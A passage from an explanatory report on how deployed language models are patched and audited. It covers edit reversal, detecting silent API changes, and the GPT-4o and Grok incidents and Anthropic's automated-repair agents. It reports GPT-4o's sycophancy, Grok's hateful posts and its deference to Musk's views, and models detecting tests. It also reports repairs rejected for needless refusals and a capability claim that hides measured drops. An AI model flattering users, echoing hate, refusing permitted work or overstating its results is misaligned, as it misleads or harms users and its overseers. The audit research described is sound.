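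Reversing every edit would be a mistake if the model contains useful corrections as well as harmful edits. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, shrink only the parts of the large components that affect chosen facts. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, 74 percent of the edits they wanted to keep still gave the same output, compared with 21 percent when they removed the large components entirely. A simpler baseline, re-editing, kept 85 percent. Their selective method also needs a list of the edits to reverse, and they claim that edits can be separated only when there are a moderate number of them.

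### With query access

Most people use commercial models through an API, an interface to a model on the company's servers. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), users have no guarantee that this model stays the same. The paper's method finds prompts for which the model's top next tokens are nearly tied, because even a tiny change to the model can then alter the output. It sends those prompts regularly and compares the replies.

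*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) instead tracks the probabilities of a single next token, which only some companies provide. This can detect changes such as fine-tuning because they typically affect all of a model's weights. A ROME edit changes one matrix, but every token passes through that matrix, so the probabilities might still shift slightly. An edit in GRACE's side memory would have no effect on a prompt outside its radius. New hardware or a new instruction can also change the probabilities, so detecting a change doesn't identify the patch.

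Comparing whole replies from before and after a patch can reveal more. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found previously undocumented differences between the preview and stable releases of a Gemini model. But neither method it tested detected that another model had been fine-tuned to assume its user was a woman. Both instead reported that its replies were shorter and less detailed, which was a real side effect of the training. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method that gives both versions the same prompts and tests the differences statistically, which reduces false alarms. An auditor can make these comparisons only with access to the earlier version or a saved set of its replies, so a hospital that depends on an assistant should save the assistant's answers about drug doses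 before each patch.

Claims of removal are the hardest to confirm this way. If an auditor gets the woman's address out of the model, the claim is false, but if the auditor fails, somebody else might still succeed. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) trained classifiers to tell from a model's replies whether it had undergone unlearning with NPO or RMU, but detecting unlearning doesn't show that it worked.

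Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, looked for inputs that bring back old answers without changing the weights. They trained a prefix of sixteen vectors on 1,000 edited facts, then tested it on 1,000 others. Across three models and five editors, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the prefix restored the original model's most probable next token in 80 percent of cases on average. A prefix made of ordinary text restored it in 49 percent.

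Mathematically, an edit computed for one key has less effect on a different key, which partly explains why the prefix recovered some facts. The prefix changed the keys so much that MEMIT's contribution fell by 64 to 87 percent. However, the contribution fell by a similar amount for facts that the prefix failed to recover, so something else must also matter.

Baser and colleagues present the text version as a tool for auditors with query access. An auditor could send the finished prompt through an API, but finding it required gradients from the edited model's weights. The researchers showed that their vector prefixes work across editing methods, but did not show that a text prompt found on one model works on another. Their facts came from CounterFact, where edits replace true statements with false ones. The vector prefixes improved recall of true facts even in unedited models, so they may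 work partly by making a model more likely to state true facts. The painkiller edit instead replaces a wrong dose with the right one, and these tests don't show whether a prefix would bring the wrong dose back.

### Whether a small change is easier to audit

A common argument for surgical editing is that a small change is easier to audit. This argument depends on two premises: a change to fewer weights is easier to find, and an auditor who has found the change can predict its effects.

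A small change is easiest to check when the auditor has both the original and the patched weights. If they differ in only one matrix, the patch made no direct changes anywhere else, and for a ROME edit the difference also contains the edited key. Without the original weights, the size of the change matters less than how clear a trace it leaves. Youssef and colleagues traced MEND's edits, which change six matrices, almost perfectly, but traced hardly any of AlphaEdit's, which change five. Minder and colleagues could usually identify the purpose of a narrow fine-tune, though fine-tuning can change far more weights than an edit does. If the auditor can only query the model, a small change may well be harder to find, because fewer replies differ.

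After a ROME edit, an auditor can calculate exactly how much the edited layer's output moves for any text. The auditor can't work out the model's reply from this alone, because the reply also depends on all the later layers, and no formula gives their combined effect. Studies of causal tracing also found that even a strong trace was a poor guide to what an edit would do.

Suppose the developer fixes the painkiller's dose with one ROME edit and accurately documents the old and new weights, the layer, the key, the target value, and the text sample used to estimate C. The auditor subtracts the old weights from the new ones and finds a rank-one difference in the stated matrix and no other changes. The assistant now says "four grams a day" in reply to a hundred rewordings of the question, and its answers about other drugs haven't changed.

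Then a parent asks how much of the painkiller to give a small child. Before the edit, the assistant said the dose depended on the child's weight, but now it says four grams a day. The drug's name produces nearly the same key in both questions, so the edit applies almost in full to a question the developer never considered. This case is invented, but it fits the suspicion Liu and colleagues raised in "Is Model Editing Built on Sand?" that an edit can take effect based on the name alone, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

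Once the mistake came to light, the developer could still use the documentation to find the cause and withdraw the edit within minutes. The auditor could also use it beforehand to search a large collection of medical questions for those with keys close to k\*. These would be the questions that the edit affects most, probably including those about children. Someone would then have to read the assistant's answers to these questions. A fine-tuned patch needs the same kind of testing, but there is no single key to guide the search.

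### Whether the law requires a record

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date, including information about training, testing and evaluation results, and to give it on request to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The Act exempts models with public weights and a free, open licence unless they pose a systemic risk. It sets no minimum size for changes that must be documented, and it doesn't explicitly require a log of individual weight edits.

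The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign it promise to update their documentation when relevant information changes, including for new versions of the same model, and to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. A company could still decide that correcting one drug's dose isn't a relevant change.

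The rules require even less of a hospital that edits someone else's model. Under European Commission guidelines from the same month, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A ROME edit needs at most twenty steps of gradient descent and one formula, so it falls far below that threshold, even if the new answer is dangerous.

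## How developers have repaired deployed models

The law rarely requires a company to disclose small changes, so outsiders learn about patches to commercial assistants mostly when something goes wrong in public and the company explains what happened. OpenAI and xAI both gave such explanations in 2025. Their quickest repairs were changes to the written instructions given to their models, and OpenAI also restored an older version of its model.

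### GPT-4o becomes a flatterer

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps of the repair. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI was trying to avoid new problems during the switch.

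OpenAI says the prompt change was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly. It published neither the wording nor any measurement of the effect, and it began replacing the new model with the old one the next day. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how well the instruction worked. In experiments, the effect of instructions has ranged from large to none.

Restoring an old version removes the flaw by discarding the whole update, so it isn't quite a patch. The GPT-4o rollback also removed changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. A rollback works only if the flaw is new. If every saved version of an assistant gives the wrong dose for a painkiller, the developer has no good version to return to. OpenAI described the restored GPT-4o only as "more balanced", and its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time, so in its first statement, *Sycophancy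 in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised to refine its training methods and system prompts.

The flaw came from ordinary post-training. OpenAI fine-tunes each new version on good replies, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the company judged that several changes that each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. When Arif and colleagues combined learned prefixes that each fixed one flaw in Llama 2, the prefixes also interfered with one another.

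OpenAI's tests before launch did not catch the problem. The new version did well in standard evaluations, and a small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was probably a poor check for sycophancy, since people who enjoy flattery will reward it in a trial just as they do with a thumbs-up.

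After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behaviour problems block a release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

### Grok's instructions go wrong twice

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, it began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorization, bypassing the company's review process, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025).

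xAI promised three things: to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't name the person responsible or give details of the change.

The second failure came less than two months later, on July 8, when Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation, published that Friday, that an update on the night of July 7 had accidentally restored a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

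xAI looked for the cause by ablation, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changed. It blamed three passages. One told Grok "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. According to xAI, these made Grok echo hatred already in a thread. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

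Here, finding the fault showed directly how to repair it, whereas causal tracing has mostly failed to show how to repair weights. An engineer can delete a sentence and run the bot again without changing the weights. However, xAI's explanation gave no figures for how much each passage contributed, and several passages together could have produced behaviour that none of them would cause alone.

### Grok 4 and a flaw outside the prompt

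Later that week, users found that Grok 4, xAI's new model, looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as abortion and immigration. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes a test in which a user asked Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and Grok searched X for Musk's posts about it. When the question was worded with "who should one" instead of "who do you", Grok gave a longer answer with a range of sources.

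xAI said that Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said. Nothing in the published prompt told Grok to do this, so xAI had no faulty line to delete and added new ones instead. By July 15, the prompt told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Two days earlier, the prompt had included a note that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", but the note did not specify what kind.

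A second addition dealt with Grok's surname. Grok 4 has none, so when users asked for it, the model searched the web and found a viral joke calling it MechaHitler. The earlier failure had left text online that a later model picked up, and repairing the old bot could not have removed it. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows these prompts, found a new instruction among the published changes that told Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added "even when asked", so the first wording presumably hadn't covered every case.

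### What the published prompts let outsiders check

Because xAI published its prompts on GitHub, Willison could read the exact wording of a repair on the day the company announced it. OpenAI's account of its interim prompt doesn't make this possible. But a published prompt is useful for an audit only if it is the one the company runs. Willison found that the passage about offending people, which xAI blamed for the July failure, had never appeared in the published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and he recommended updating it automatically with every change.

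The gap also makes the cause harder to establish. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI changed Grok's public instructions to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) suggests that Grok's instructions probably played a role in the hateful posts that followed. xAI instead attributed the posts to old instructions that outsiders hadn't seen. Both sets could have contributed, and only someone with the full prompt could test them separately.

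Journalists have also experimented with the published prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes an analysis in which reporters gave Grok's past system prompts to the model through its API and asked it 41 political questions. They concluded that xAI had repeatedly adjusted the public version to favour conservative positions, sometimes after complaints from Musk. Such a test can isolate the effect of the instructions because the reporters can change the prompt while keeping the model the same. It can't fully recreate an earlier version of the bot if some of its instructions were never published or its weights have since changed.

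### Anthropic's automated repairs

Evidence from 2026 comes from experiments rather than emergency repairs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether AI agents could find fixes for known flaws by themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the agents ten such flaws to fix, including sycophancy, deception, privacy violations and compliance with harmful requests under attack. The agents worked on open models with two to seven billion weights, none made by Anthropic.

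Five agents worked on each flaw for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and received scores from three to five safety benchmarks without seeing the test questions. It could use LoRA, preference tuning, changes to the model's internal vectors or any other method except copying answers from a stronger model.

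Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 56 percent used supervised fine-tuning and 28 percent used preference tuning. In 63 percent, the agents added protection for general ability, such as a drift penalty or ordinary instruction data. The method closest to a targeted edit was refusal-direction editing, which aims to make the model resist attacks by altering it along the direction in its internal vectors associated with refusing. The agents combined this with safety fine-tuning.

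These choices are weak evidence that fine-tuning works best. The agents first read the literature and tended to follow it. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods relied on one published idea, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The half-hour limit also discouraged reinforcement learning.

One winning method did use a theory to choose which part of the model to train. To make Gemma 2 more honest under pressure, an agent trained a LoRA adapter only in the attention part of each layer, not the MLPs, on the theory that MLPs hold facts. The training data paired prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model learned to correct false statements and accept true ones. This closed 82 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Someone would need to repeat the training in the MLPs to tell whether the choice of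 location helped.

On sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted what the agents could do and compared the best results.

| Methods allowed | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data | 6.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5 |
| The same, plus a KL term | 18.7 |
| Any method | 26.4 |

The KL term can be used to limit drift on ordinary text, as in constrained fine-tuning, or to train the model to answer a question under pressure the way a frozen copy answers it without pressure. Each row comes from a single run on one small model, so the gap between the first two rows means little, but the gain from the KL term is large.

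### How the agents' side effects were checked

Scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell after all ten of the agents' repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Anthropic nevertheless says in its summary that the agents found fixes for all ten flaws "without degrading capabilities". The repairs passed the capability check because it rejected a method only when its confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to fail. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse in ability but can't certify that ability is unchanged. Four times as many questions would roughly halve the drop that could go undetected.

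Gains on one safety benchmark did not always carry over to others. When the agents optimized a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model processes), the best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0 percent on one related benchmark and made the model worse on another (−11.9 percent). Repairs carried over better when the agents optimized several benchmarks at once, and for each of the ten flaws the top method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

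In a further experiment, agents tried to repair ten flaws at once in two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion weights. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour over a conversation and a judge scores the result. Chen and colleagues added checks for broken text, needless refusals, signs that the model had detected the test, and any flaw that got worse. On the smaller model, 69 of the 73 rejected repairs failed because of needless refusals. The highest-scoring of these reached 48.0 on the safety measure, while the best repair that passed reached 21.6. Without the refusal check, the agents would have chosen a less helpful model and reported more than twice the improvement.

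The experiment closest to a commercial repair used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, could change only the training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the gap on the ten flaws, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. The comparison favours the agent because it chose its best solution using the same kind of audit as the comparison. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive further reinforcement learning.

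An earlier Anthropic-supported system, which Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built to repair safety failures automatically, is also based on fine-tuning.

### Why surgical edits are missing from these accounts

Neither OpenAI nor xAI describes a locate-and-edit repair in its statements on these incidents. These few public statements don't prove that companies never edit weights in production, because both companies were explaining failures that the public had already noticed. A company that quietly corrected one fact with a rank-one edit would have no public failure to explain. xAI's promised fix to the underlying model could also have been almost any kind of change.

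Some repairs can be made quickly. OpenAI changed its prompt about two days after finishing the rollout and restored the old model by the following Tuesday. These incidents don't show whether another patch would have worked better, because neither company published a comparison of different repairs on the same flaw. A LoRA trained against sycophancy might have kept the useful parts of OpenAI's update, but it might also have taken weeks to test.

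OpenAI and xAI do not explain why they didn't use surgical edits, so their reasons have to be inferred. OpenAI already had a saved version of GPT-4o, whose behaviour it knew from daily use by millions of people, and a pipeline for training the next one. It could restore that version and adjust the pipeline without any new technique. Sycophancy is also a disposition, so ROME would have had no key to edit. Grok's failures in May and early July came from its instructions, so editing the weights would have left the faulty text in place.
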